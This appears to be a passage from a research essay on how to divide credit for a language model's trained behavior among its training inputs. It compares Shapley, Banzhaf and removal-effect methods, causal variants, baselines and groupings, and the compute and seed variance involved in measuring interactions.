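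Banzhaf values therefore don't work as shares of a total, and with many necessary inputs they become tiny. If a behavior needed ten inputs, each would get 1/512, and together they would account for about 2% of it. Like the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value of each input is the same whether all the inputs are necessary or any one suffices.

The Banzhaf value's main advantage is stability when the random seed changes. Wang and Jia valued 20 training images, five of them mislabeled, in five runs that differed only in the random seed. The average correlation between runs was about 0.001 for rankings by removal effect, 0.038 for rankings by Shapley value and 0.856 for rankings by Banzhaf value. A developer who used removal effects or Shapley values to find the mislabeled images would have relied on rankings that were mostly noise.

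The Banzhaf value's advantage is smaller when there are few inputs. Wang and Jia derive how much error in the value function each rule can tolerate before the error reverses the ranking of two clearly different inputs. By their formulas, the Banzhaf value tolerates about 2.2 times as much error as the Shapley value when there are nine inputs, but the same amount when there are three. With three inputs, the difference between any two inputs' values is always the same under both rules, so both rules rank the inputs in the same order.

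### The case for Shapley values

The best argument for Shapley values is that they avoid double counting. Sempere's *Shapley values* gives an example from charity. Two donors with $1,000 each can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of benefit, or separately fund two projects worth 10 units each. In the joint project, each donor's removal effect is 15, because neither could fund it alone. If both donors maximize their removal effects, they choose the joint project and produce 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so donors who maximize Shapley values choose the separate projects.

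Sempere also considers the invention of calculus, which would have happened with either Newton or Leibniz alone. Removal effects therefore give neither any credit, while Shapley values give each half. Shapley values also don't depend on who acted first, so a charity that sends vaccination reminders can't claim credit for all the extra vaccinations just because a government had already built the clinics.

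A developer could use the same reasoning. Two teams that contribute jointly necessary inputs shouldn't both report the full improvement as their own, at least if someone will add up the reports. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the "Why"*, go further and argue that any trustworthy attribution must add up exactly to the total change, because otherwise the explanation would be incomplete or misleading.

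Sempere's donors, however, don't always do better with Shapley values. Suppose one of them has already committed $1,000 to the joint project and can't take it back. The other should now join, since that produces 15 units instead of 10. Removal effects correctly favor joining, 15 to 10, but Shapley values favor staying out, 10 to 7.5. Comparing the total benefit of the available options gives the right answer in both situations, without dividing that benefit into shares.

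Ghorbani and Zou instead argue from fairness. They reject removal effects because, they say, these violate conditions that any equitable valuation of data should meet. But they list only the null player, symmetry and additivity conditions, and removal effects satisfy all three. Removal effects fail a condition that isn't on the list, efficiency, which requires the shares to add up to the total. Adding efficiency leaves the Shapley value as the only rule that meets every condition, but the argument for preferring it to removal effects then depends entirely on that requirement.

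Their experiments give a more practical reason to use it, which is that it can help find unusual data. When they used records from 22 British health centers to predict colon cancer, the data from Nottingham had a clearly negative Shapley value. Age was the strongest predictor of diagnosis in general, but in Nottingham the patients who were later diagnosed were not noticeably older than the others. Finding unusual data this way doesn't require efficiency, however. As Wang and Jia note, people who look for bad data need only a ranking, and multiplying every value by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking.

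### Doubts about efficiency and additivity

*Feature Importance* (2023) questions why the importance of a statistical model's variables should add up to anything, since interactions suggest that it won't. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) warns that forcing it to add up may distort the results. A report that lists the joint effect of several factors separately is also complete, so on this view Zhou and colleagues are wrong to say that a sound method must distribute all of that effect among the factors.

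A more technical objection concerns additivity. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the sum of two games has no very meaningful interpretation. They quote a game theory textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, which describes additivity as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" (symmetry and null player).

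In the bribery example, the finding that P deserves four times as much credit as S depends on additivity. Efficiency and symmetry require only that S and F get equal shares and that P gets the rest. Kumar and colleagues describe a rule that drops additivity and gives nothing to null players and equal shares to everyone else. Under that rule, P, S and F would each get 1/3.

There is a reasonable defense for training inputs. Suppose a developer tests two prompts. One brings out the behavior if training included P and at least one of S and F, and the other does so only if training included all three. Now take two other prompts, one of which requires P and S while the other requires P and F. For every combination of inputs, the two pairs of prompts produce the same number of responses with the behavior: one if training included P and S but not F, one if it included P and F but not S, two if it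 included all three, and none otherwise.

In the second test, the other conditions give P half the credit for each prompt, for a total of 1, and give S and F a total of 1/2 each. If shares may depend only on overall rates, the first test must produce the same totals. The prompt that needs all three inputs gives each of them 1/3, so the other prompt must give 2/3 to P and 1/6 each to S and F. Additivity therefore makes sense for someone who cares only about rates. Someone who wants to explain a single response has less reason to accept it, because it makes the shares for that response depend on how we would divide credit for others.

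Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that dropping additivity also has a drawback. If P adds 50 percentage points to a behavior and S independently adds 5, their alternative rule gives each 27.5 points.

### Is a Shapley value a causal effect?

A rule could meet every reasonable standard of fairness and still not measure anything causal. Whether a Shapley value does depends first on the value function. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) defines v(T) as the expected outcome when someone sets the variables in T to chosen values, regardless of what would normally determine them. Each difference between two such outcomes is the effect of an intervention. The same is true of a value function that comes from retraining, because the developer actually adds or removes the inputs, but it may not be true of one that comes from observed correlations.

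The Shapley value is then an average of causal effects. Witter and colleagues conclude that it supports statements such as "High family income increased acceptance probability by 10%". The 10% is an average over many backgrounds and may not match the effect in any of them, though a reader would naturally take the sentence to describe a single change in income with everything else held fixed. In the bribery example, P's Shapley value is 2/3, but adding P changes the behavior measure by 0 when neither S nor F is present and by 1 otherwise.

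Kumar and colleagues make the same complaint about explanations of predictions. The effect of actually changing one input is only one of the many differences that the Shapley value averages. They add that people usually explain an event by contrasting it with a particular alternative, and find some contrasts much more useful than others. One of their examples has the same structure as the bribery case. A beetle grows unusually long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. The temperature explains how it differs from beetles with normal wings better than either mutation does, because only the temperature is necessary. The temperature also has the highest Shapley value, but that value is 2/3, which doesn't show that the temperature is necessary.

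An average is useful to a company that is deciding which principles to reuse in many future pipelines and doesn't know which other inputs will be present. But the company would do better to weight those pipelines by how likely it is to build them. The Shapley weights reflect a random order of arrival, which is rarely how a company chooses its inputs.

The averaged effects are also specific to one measure of behavior. Tamine and colleagues evaluated their nine data sources with three different reward models. The values were broadly consistent, but under one reward model two sources, ShareGPT and UltraChat, stood apart from the rest. They conclude that these values depend on the chosen measure and aren't intrinsic to the data.

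The individual effects are more useful than their average to a developer with a particular pipeline. The Shapley value of filtering is 9.4 points, but no two of the four models in the experiment by Tice and colleagues differ by that amount. The value therefore matters only to someone who needs the credits for filtering and for the documents to add up to 40.5 points.

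## How do baseline, grouping and order change the shares?

A developer computing the Shapley value of a principle must decide what to train on when the principle is absent, what counts as one input, and which orders of adding the inputs to average over. Each decision can change the shares even though the trained model stays the same.

### What replaces a missing input

"Without the principle" could mean with no principle, with a vaguer one or with its opposite. Suppose a model trained without prompts about bribery refuses bribes in 20% of tests, whatever principle the developers used. When training includes those prompts, the model refuses in 80% of tests with the principle "never accept a bribe", 60% with "behave ethically", 20% with no principle and 0% with "accept bribes". The table shows the effects of "never accept a bribe" and of the prompts, in percentage points.

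| What replaces the principle | Removal effect of the principle | Shapley value of the principle | Shapley value of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| "Behave ethically" | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| "Accept bribes" | 80 | 40 | 20 |

The total gain is 60 points in every row, but the principle's share of it ranges from a sixth to two thirds. The second row suits a developer who wonders whether the specific wording was worth the effort, and the third suits one who worries about someone tampering with the principle.

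*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) connects the choice of baseline with norm theory, a psychological account of explanation in which people compare an event with whatever they consider normal in the context. A company that always trains on some principle would probably compare a new principle with the old one rather than with no principle.

Pretraining is harder to remove. If we follow Zhang and colleagues and skip only its updates, the later updates start from random parameters, and a small amount of post-training can't produce a model that writes sentences, so pretraining counts as necessary for every behavior. The score of a model trained without pretraining also depends on the test. The model would give no usable written answers, but it would choose the aligned option about half the time if testers only compared the probabilities of two options.

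A realistic alternative corpus is a more useful baseline than no pretraining. Suppose a model refuses bribes 60% of the time, and would refuse none if pretraining, a principle or seed prompts were missing. With no pretraining as the baseline, each input gets a third of the credit, or 20 points. Now suppose the baseline is another corpus the company could have used, and that the same principle and prompts would have produced 50% refusals with it. The principle and the prompts split those 50 points equally, and all three inputs split the other 10 equally. The corpus's share falls from 33% to 6%, and the principle and the prompts get 47% each. The corpus's share is smaller because it now measures the effect of choosing this corpus over the other one, rather than the effect of pretraining at all.

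The pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues includes several realistic baselines. Before post-training, the corpus with documents about well-behaved AIs gave a misalignment rate on the article questions 35.5 points lower than the unfiltered corpus, 21.7 points lower than the filtered one, and 41.6 points lower than the one with documents about badly behaved AIs. After post-training, with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" system prompt, the rate was 24.2 points lower than with the unfiltered corpus. A developer choosing between two of these corpora needs the figure for that pair, measured after the post-training they plan to use.

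### What counts as one input

When pretraining, a principle and seed prompts are jointly necessary, pretraining gets 1/3 of the responsibility. If we split pretraining into two corpora, web pages and code, and the behavior needs both, each of the four inputs gets 1/4, so pretraining as a whole gets 1/2. It also gets 1/2 if we leave it whole and merge the principle and the prompts into one input, "the bribery dataset".

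Splitting an input can also lower its share. Suppose either pretraining corpus would have been enough, given the principle and the prompts. If the two corpora are counted separately, each gets 1/12, so pretraining gets 1/6 in total. This is because a corpus completes the behavior only when the principle and the prompts come before both corpora, which happens in a sixth of the orders.

The effect is larger if we count every document as an input. Suppose the behavior appears once any fraction q of a very large corpus is present, along with the principle and the prompts. In a random order, a document completes the behavior only if the principle and the prompts both arrive before that fraction of the documents does. Each arrives that early with probability q, so the documents together get q² of the credit. Pretraining is equally necessary whatever the value of q, but the documents' share is 81%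 if the behavior needs nine tenths of the corpus, 25% if it needs half and 1% if it needs a tenth.

When money depends on the shares, people have a reason to choose the grouping that pays them most. People usually value datasets from several owners by treating each owner's data as a single player, and an owner can exploit this by dividing the data among subsidiaries. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a shell company attack. The paper proves that splitting a group raises its expected total value if all the data come from the same distribution and performance depends on the amount of data in a certain way. This second condition holds, for example, when the gains from extra data shrink quickly at first and then more slowly.

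To test the effect of grouping, researchers fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 30 logos from each of four brands. When they split Google's images into a group of 20 and a group of 10, and did the same with Sprite's, both brands' total shares rose substantially. Each then got more credit than Vodafone, even for images generated from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone".

To rule out such manipulation, Lee and colleagues add a condition called faithfulness to group versions of the four Shapley conditions. It requires a group's value to stay the same however the rest of the data is divided. They prove that the only rule satisfying all five conditions is to compute the Shapley value of each data point and add up the values within each group. With this rule, splitting the logos no longer changed the brands' shares much. The rule also gave more consistent results on medical records from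 442 people with diabetes. When the researchers treated groups as single players, each of three age groups ranked first under at least one way of grouping the patients, but the youngest group always ranked first when they added up individual values.

An exact calculation takes a lot of compute because it needs the model's performance for every subset of the individual data points. Lee and colleagues' approximation needs a number of evaluations roughly proportional to the number of data points, times a power of its logarithm. For a large group, adding up separate estimates for each point would need roughly the square of the number of data points. But each evaluation normally means training a model, so even the approximation is far from feasible for a pretraining corpus. Many of the subsets are also too small to train a language model. The researchers suggest filling these up with uninformative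 data, such as examples with shuffled labels, which adds another choice of baseline.

Faithfulness also assumes that everyone agrees on what an individual data point is. This is fairly clear for images but not for a constitution. We could count Khursheed and colleagues' constitution as one input, as five principles or as the thousands of documents that a model wrote from it. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Data Value* that a developer could also treat generated data as one contribution and the service that generated them as another. They call the boundary of a unit "a design choice". Lee and colleagues' rule prevents people from gaining by regrouping the units, but not by redefining them. It also doesn't stop an owner from gaining by copying someone else's valuable data, a problem that Lee and colleagues leave open.

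### Combinations that cannot exist

Ordinary Shapley values require the behavior measure for every combination of inputs, but a filter can't do anything without data. Suppose generated data raise the rate of honest answers by 40 points, and filtering the data adds another 20. These results don't determine the filter's gain without the data. If we set that gain to zero, the data get 50 points of credit and the filter gets 10. If we set it to 20, the data get 40 and the filter gets 20. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a label-auditing service, whose credit depends on the value assumed for it when there are no labels to audit.

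One solution is to average only over feasible orders, in which every input comes after the inputs it needs. Here the only feasible order is data and then filter, so the data get 40 points and the filter gets 20, without any assumption about the missing case. Faigle and Kern proposed this for cooperative games in 1992, and *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) applied the idea to explanations of model predictions. The 2019 method drops the symmetry condition and allows any set of weights on the orders, but the shares still add up to the total, and the null player and additivity conditions still hold.

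The choice of orders made a large difference in Frye and colleagues' example, a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. When they weighted all orders equally, sex got a relatively small share of the model's accuracy. When they put age, sex, race and native country before features such as education and marital status, sex got the largest share. Sex by itself carried information about several of the later features, including occupation and hours worked.

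Feasible orders are less attractive when inputs are jointly necessary. Suppose a behavior needs a corpus, a principle and a filter, which enter the pipeline in that order.

| Orders counted | Corpus | Principle | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six, equally | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Production order only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse order only | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The filter gets everything in the second row because nothing happens until it arrives. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this a formal condition. If an outcome needs every input in a feasible set, only the inputs that no other input in the set depends on may get credit. But this repeats the mistake advertisers make when they credit a sale entirely to the last click.

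Frye and colleagues describe putting causes before their effects as a way to favor root causes. This order favors them when inputs can substitute for each other, because the first one added gets the credit and the later ones add nothing. Zheng and colleagues show that an exact copy of a dataset gets half the credit under ordinary Shapley values, but none if the original must come first. With jointly necessary inputs, the same order favors the last one. Zheng and colleagues also prove that swapping any two neighboring inputs moves an amount of credit equal to the size of their interaction.

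It may also be unclear which input comes first. In Khursheed and colleagues' pipeline, a model wrote the seed prompts to fit the principles, so the principles came first. If a principle and the prompts were jointly necessary for a 60% refusal rate, the prompts, added last, would get all 60 points. If another developer collected the prompts first, wrote the principle afterwards and ended up with exactly the same training data, the principle would get all 60 points.

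Heskes and colleagues raise the related objection that order can matter even if the earlier input has no influence on the later one. Their example is a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. If we assume that the first input precedes the second but doesn't affect it, the asymmetric values are 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second.

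### Effects that pass through the data

A principle usually shapes a model through the data it helps to generate. Its total effect is the change in behavior when developers replace the principle, generate new data and train again. Its direct effect is the change when they replace it but keep the same data. If the principle only guides the answers in the training examples, and developers delete it from those examples before training, its direct effect is zero, though its total effect could still be large. A principle that also guides the filter and the reward model, as in Khursheed and colleagues' pipeline, could affect the model even if the answers stayed the same.

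A causal graph is a diagram of such routes, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. do-Shapley values apply the Shapley formula to interventions on this graph, which set some variables and let the others follow from their usual causes. Witter and colleagues explain that setting a variable makes everything upstream of it redundant if all the upstream influence passes through that variable. For example, if a principle acts only through the dataset, fixing the principle changes nothing once we have fixed the dataset.

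Suppose a company's models give honest answers 20% of the time on average, across the principles it might have chosen. With the principle it did choose, the average is 60% across the datasets that a model might generate from it. With the actual dataset, the rate is 80%. There are three reasonable ways to divide the gain of 60 points:

| Rule | Principle | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effects only | 0 | 60 |
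| do-Shapley, both orders | 20 | 40 |
| do-Shapley, principle first | 40 | 20 |

In the second row, the principle adds 40 points if we set it before the dataset and nothing if we set it after, so its share is the average, 20 points. Heskes and colleagues found the same three patterns in an example where the season affects bike rentals only through the temperature. They reject the first because it ignores root causes that act indirectly. They think the choice between the other two may depend on context, since some psychological theories suggest that people mainly credit the root cause and others suggest that they average over scenarios.

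*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes that the causal graph is known and that the data are enough to determine the effect of each intervention. Developers who built the pipeline can meet both conditions, but they still have to choose a baseline. The 20% in the example is an average over principles the company "might have chosen", so someone has to decide which principles those are and how likely each was.

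### Which choices a purpose can settle

A specific decision often determines the baseline, grouping and order. If a company is considering replacing its web corpus, the baseline is the corpus it would use instead. Anything it would have to replace at the same time belongs in the same group, and everything else stays in place. The company can then compare the two pipelines directly and doesn't need shares.

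The order is also clear for a company adding synthetic examples made from its own dataset. It should value the new examples with the original data already present. Zheng and colleagues tested this on census records and on images of handwritten digits and letters. They ranked the synthetic examples by several methods and added the highest-ranked ones to the original data. Rankings calculated with the original data present generally led to more accurate models than ordinary Shapley values, removal effects or random choice.

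If the purpose is to pay contributors, a contract can specify the units and the baseline. Lee and colleagues' faithfulness condition is a good reason not to let owners choose their own groups. The resulting shares are an agreed division of the money and don't measure how much of the model's behavior each contributor caused.

No decision of this kind settles how to divide an effect that needed several inputs. In *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026) let users give some orders more weight than others, and they concede that no later task can serve as an undisputed test of those weights. They treat the weights as the evaluator's preference and recommend reporting results for a range of them. Suppose a principle and a set of seed prompts are jointly necessary. If orders with the principle first receive a proportion w of the weight, the prompts get a share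 of w and the principle gets the rest. Each input's share can therefore be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on the weights.

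## Can interactions be measured with an affordable number of training runs?

Once a developer has chosen a behavior measure and a baseline, the size of an interaction is a matter of fact, but measuring it takes training runs. Six inputs have 64 combinations. Tice and colleagues used roughly 20,000 Nvidia H100 chip-hours to train each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models. Training a model of that size for every combination would take about 1.3 million chip-hours, not counting repeat runs with other random seeds.

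The developer can greatly reduce compute by reusing pretrained models. If two of the six inputs change the pretraining corpus and the other four apply afterwards, the developer needs only four pretrained models and can post-train each in 16 ways. Pretraining then takes 80,000 chip-hours. However, the interaction between the two corpus changes is still estimated from only four pretraining runs, and anything unusual about one of them affects all 16 models built on it.

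### What a fraction of the combinations leaves out

A fractional factorial design requires training models on only a chosen fraction of the combinations. To see what this loses, suppose a behavior depends in one of two ways on a principle, a set of seed prompts and a filter. The table gives the percentage of responses that show the behavior.

| Inputs present | Each input adds 20 points | All three together add 40 points to a base rate of 20% |
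|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 |
| Any one | 20 | 20 |
| Any two | 40 | 20 |
| All three | 60 | 60 |

A developer who can afford four of the eight runs might train the three models with a single input and the one with all three. The results would be 20%, 20%, 20% and 60% in both cases, so the developer couldn't tell three separate contributions from one joint effect. The other four runs would distinguish the two cases but could lead to a worse error. In the second case, the joint effect, they would all give 20%, and the developer would conclude that none of the inputs matters.

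For six inputs, the standard designs are as follows, at 20,000 chip-hours per run.

| Runs | Chip-hours | What the design can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,280,000 | Nothing |
| 32 | 640,000 | Each pair's interaction from the interaction of the other four inputs |
| 16 | 320,000 | Each pair's interaction from that of at least one other pair |
| 8 | 160,000 | Each input's own effect from the interactions of two pairs |

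When inputs are jointly necessary, the interactions among three or more of them are as large as the main effects. This undermines the usual defense of these designs, which is that such interactions tend to be small. A factorial experiment estimates each effect by comparing the average of one half of the runs with the average of the other half. For an input's main effect, the halves are the runs with and without it. For a pair's interaction, one half has both inputs or neither, and the other half has exactly one. Suppose the behavior appears only when all six inputs are present, at a rate of 60%. Then only one of the 64 runs shows it, and that run raises the average of its half by 60/32, or 1.9 percentage points. Every effect has this size, from the main effects to the interaction of all six inputs.

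Removing inputs one at a time works much better in this case. It takes seven runs, one with all six inputs and six with one missing, and the behavior's rate would drop from 60% to zero in each of those six. If adding an input never makes the behavior rarer, the rate must also be zero for the other 57 combinations, so 140,000 chip-hours are enough to fill in the whole table. But if the behavior is overdetermined, the rate is 60% in all seven runs, and the developer learns nothing about which inputs can replace which. Removing every pair takes another 15 runs, and even those reveal nothing if three inputs are each sufficient.

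### How much do runs with identical inputs differ?

If the behavior measure has a standard deviation of σ across random seeds, an interaction calculated from four single runs has a standard error of 2σ, because each run adds its own error. A removal effect calculated from two runs has a standard error of about 1.4σ. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a removal effect therefore takes four times as many runs.

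*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied this spread in pretraining by comparing ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their starting parameters and the arrangement of their training data. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent within each size, but the models agreed much less on individual questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the ten largest models were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. A four-cell comparison that included one of them could show an interaction that has nothing to do with the inputs.

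Because of the disagreement about individual questions, a developer would have to repeat each of the four cells with several seeds to explain a single response.

These models are small, and the tests measure knowledge and reasoning, not alignment. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) studies a behavior closer to safety researchers' concerns. It fine-tuned models five times on the same data, changing only the seed, and scored how harmful their answers were. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters could score 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Part of that gap comes from randomness in generating the answers.

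A range of 9 points across five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points, so an interaction estimated from four single runs would have a standard error of about 8. A developer would need about five seeds per cell, or 20 runs, for an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 10 points at the usual significance threshold. Most behaviors in that study varied less, but a developer doesn't know in advance how much a behavior will vary.

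Researchers rarely train that many. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, uses three seeds and notes that comparisons across seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats its experiments three times and reports the mean. Three runs give a more reliable mean than one run, but a poor estimate of the spread. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

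### Estimating effects from a single training run

Several methods avoid retraining by using information from the run that produced the model. Zhang and colleagues estimate what would have happened if training had skipped one stage's updates and carried on with the rest. Their method starts from the change that each update made to the parameters. It then uses the curvature of the training loss (how fast its slope changes) to estimate how later updates amplified or shrank that change. The result, E(t), is the estimated effect of step t on the final parameters, which the method converts into an effect on behavior:

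effect of a stage ≈ sum over its steps t of [slope of the behavior measure at the final model · E(t)]

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. E(t) doesn't depend on the test question, so a developer can calculate it once and reuse it for any behavior with a smooth measure, such as the log-probability of an answer.

The estimate is first-order, which means that it extends a straight line from the actual model to the hypothetical one. It becomes unreliable when the two are far apart, and Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the error:

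error ≤ ½ × L × D² × exp(2ηΛ × steps from the start of the stage to the end of training)

D is the total size of the stage's updates, η is the highest learning rate, Λ measures how unstable training is, and L combines several constants that describe how quickly the slopes change. If ηΛ is 0.001, the exponential factor is about 7 for a stage that starts 1,000 steps before the end and about 22,000 for one that starts 5,000 steps before it. The bound describes the worst case, and the actual error may be far smaller. But the bound is weakest for pretraining, which comes first and makes the largest changes.

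To check the estimates, the researchers retrained models with one stage left out. They report how well the estimated and actual effects correlate across test examples.

| Data | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The CelebA estimates improve for later stages, as the error bound would suggest, but the X-ray estimates are worst for the last stage. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the estimates are the right size, since the correlation would still be perfect if every estimate were half the true effect. In separate tests of running time, the largest language model had 410 million parameters, and the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters.

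The method adds up the effects of individual steps, and it would do the same for two stages. If the two stages were jointly necessary, it would count the same loss twice when predicting the effect of skipping both. Its estimates of removal effects can therefore be accurate and still contain no information about interactions.

Heidari and colleagues prove that if a method gives each input one fixed score and predicts the result of any combination by adding scores, each input makes the same predicted difference whatever else is present. The removal effect, Shapley value and Banzhaf value calculated from those predictions therefore all equal the input's score. Recalculating the scores for each combination would avoid the problem, but it requires training a model on each combination.

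The standard test of such methods can hide the failure because it only checks whether sums of scores rank the results of retraining correctly. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, a model succeeds only if its training included group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so every pair of groups gets a total of 1/2, although training on four of the six pairs succeeds and training on the other two fails. If the test used only Shapley values, a method that predicted every combination perfectly would get no credit for doing so.

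Some methods do include interactions. Influence functions estimate how removing a training example would change some target, such as the loss on a test question. Researchers usually estimate the effect of removing a group by adding its members' influences. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for every pair of examples. The term is large and positive when two examples push the target in similar ways, as near-duplicates do. For classifiers, the paper shows that similar examples with the same label tend to be redundant, while similar examples with different labels complement each other by marking the boundary between classes.

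They tested the estimates against retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, the largest model a small image classifier. The pairwise term improved the ranking of groups in every case, in one by 0.67 on a correlation scale that runs from −1 to 1. They then used the method to choose 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The fine-tuned model averaged 66.9 across seven tasks, compared with 63.0 when examples were chosen at random and 57.3 when they were chosen with ordinary influence functions, which tended to pick redundant examples. The Llama results show that penalizing overlap helps in choosing data, but not that the estimated interactions match those from retraining, which the researchers checked only on the smaller models.

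The method still adds up the examples' effects on the parameters, so the only interactions it captures come from how the target responds to the combined change. This limits its use for studying joint necessity, because it leaves out cases where one input changes what the model learns from another, as a training prompt does in inoculation prompting.

Pairs are also not enough when three inputs are necessary. Suppose removing any one, two or all three of them lowers the score by 60 points. A pairwise formula that fits single and double removals exactly has three single terms of −60 and three pair terms of +60. These add up to zero, so the formula predicts that removing all three inputs has no effect.

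A third approach divides credit within each update. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) ask how much the loss on a chosen text would have changed at each step if the model had learned from only some of the examples in that step's batch. They calculate Shapley values for each step and sum them over the run. Their first-order version is additive and takes barely longer than ordinary training. The second-order version takes about twice as long and includes interactions within a batch, so near-copies of an example reduce its value.

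Because the method follows one run, it explains that particular model rather than the average over retrained models. Wang and colleagues applied it to a GPT-2 model trained on the Pile, a collection of text from many sources. About 16% of the training texts had negative values. When they removed those texts and retrained, the model reached the same loss in about 25% fewer steps.

However, the method has a problem with interactions because each step's calculation begins with the parameters that all the earlier data produced. If a reasoning example late in training helps only because earlier text taught the model to read the problem, the method credits the late example with the whole improvement at that step and the earlier text only with what it changed at the time. In the GPT-2 run, general web text had a positive value for a mathematical passage in the first few steps, but the value soon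 became negative and then settled near zero. These values may accurately record when the loss fell, but we can't tell from them whether the later gains depended on the web text.

### Predicting the whole table from a sample of runs

A developer can train models on some of the combinations of inputs and fit a formula, called a datamodel, that predicts the results for the rest. A linear datamodel adds a fixed number of points for each input, so it has the same limits as any other set of fixed scores. Heidari and colleagues treat the value function as a table with one yes-or-no dimension for each of d inputs, which gives 2ᵈ entries. Their tensor network datamodels describe this table compactly, as a combination of much smaller tables.

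The approach depends on the difference between interaction degree and rank. The interaction degree is the largest number of inputs in any joint term of the value function. The rank is the smallest number of products that add up to the value function, where each product has one factor per input and each factor takes one value if the input is present and another if it is absent. When six inputs are jointly necessary for a 60% rate, the value function is

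v = 60 × z₁ × z₂ × z₃ × z₄ × z₅ × z₆

where each z is 1 if the input is present and 0 if it is absent. The interaction degree is six, the highest possible, so no formula that stops at pairs or triples can represent it. But the rank is only one, because a single product is enough, and that takes 12 numbers instead of 64. If any of the six inputs suffices, the value function is 60 minus 60 × (1 − z₁) × … × (1 − z₆). The degree is again six and the rank is two.

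Heidari and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems built to contain such interactions. The training examples formed 24 groups. Each problem depended on two relations, and three interchangeable groups taught each relation. They trained a small language model from scratch on each sampled subset of the groups, fitted several kinds of datamodel to the results, and used these to predict the results for other subsets. The table gives the prediction error as a fraction of the variance, so 0 is perfect.

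| Datamodel | Fitted to 512 subsets | Fitted to 1,024 subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Interactions of up to two groups | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Interactions of up to three groups | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Tensor network, sum of products | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Tensor network, chain of small tables | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Doubling the number of runs hardly improved the linear datamodel, so it is limited by its linear form rather than by a shortage of data. The tensor networks did much better when fitted to about 0.006% of the 16.8 million possible subsets. Low rank doesn't guarantee a low error, though. A third kind of tensor network, which arranges the groups in a tree, still had an error of 0.77 with 1,024 subsets.

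The advantage was smaller for a pretrained model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on combinations of ten small groups of documents that linked sports with music. From 96 fine-tuning runs, the linear datamodel explained 57.9% of the variance (R²) in held-out results. A datamodel with pairwise interactions did no better, at 56.5%, while a single tensor network explained 66.8% and an average of several tensor networks explained 73.4%.

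The 0.668 has a standard deviation of 0.084, about as large as the improvement over the linear datamodel. This standard deviation comes from 15 splits of the same runs into fitting and test sets, so it doesn't measure random variation in training. Nearly all the runs used one random seed, and only four combinations were repeated with others, so the datamodel could have learned some patterns that come from that seed rather than from the documents.

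On another task, the researchers could check the estimates against the complete table because they fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, on all 256 combinations of eight groups of news articles. They used three seeds and six settings of the fine-tuning method. With 128 combinations observed, a tensor network gave the best Banzhaf values. A method designed for Shapley values estimated them much better than any of the datamodels did. Across different numbers of observed combinations, simpler datamodels were more accurate overall than tensor networks.

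In a further experiment, Heidari and colleagues measured how much interactions matter by training models on all 256 combinations of eight groups of arithmetic problems, with three seeds. They calculated how much of the variation across combinations remained after fitting the best additive formula. This non-additive share rose to about 66% during training and fell to about 22% by the end. An additive formula would therefore describe the finished models fairly well but miss most of the variation partway through training.

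One interaction even changed sign during training. Two halves of the data on the hardest problems reinforced each other while the model was learning to solve them, but were redundant by the end, with an interaction of about −20 percentage points. A developer who stopped each run early to save money could therefore find an interaction with the wrong sign.

### Testing principles, filters and reward models

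Nearly all of this evidence concerns groups of training examples or stages of training. Removing a filter instead adds the examples that the filter had rejected. The original run never learned from those examples, so a record of its updates contains nothing about them. Heo and colleagues have a formula for adding data, which a developer could apply to the rejected examples, but they didn't test it on a filter. Removing a principle replaces the generated answers, and removing a reward model changes which responses the model learns from at every later step of reinforcement learning.

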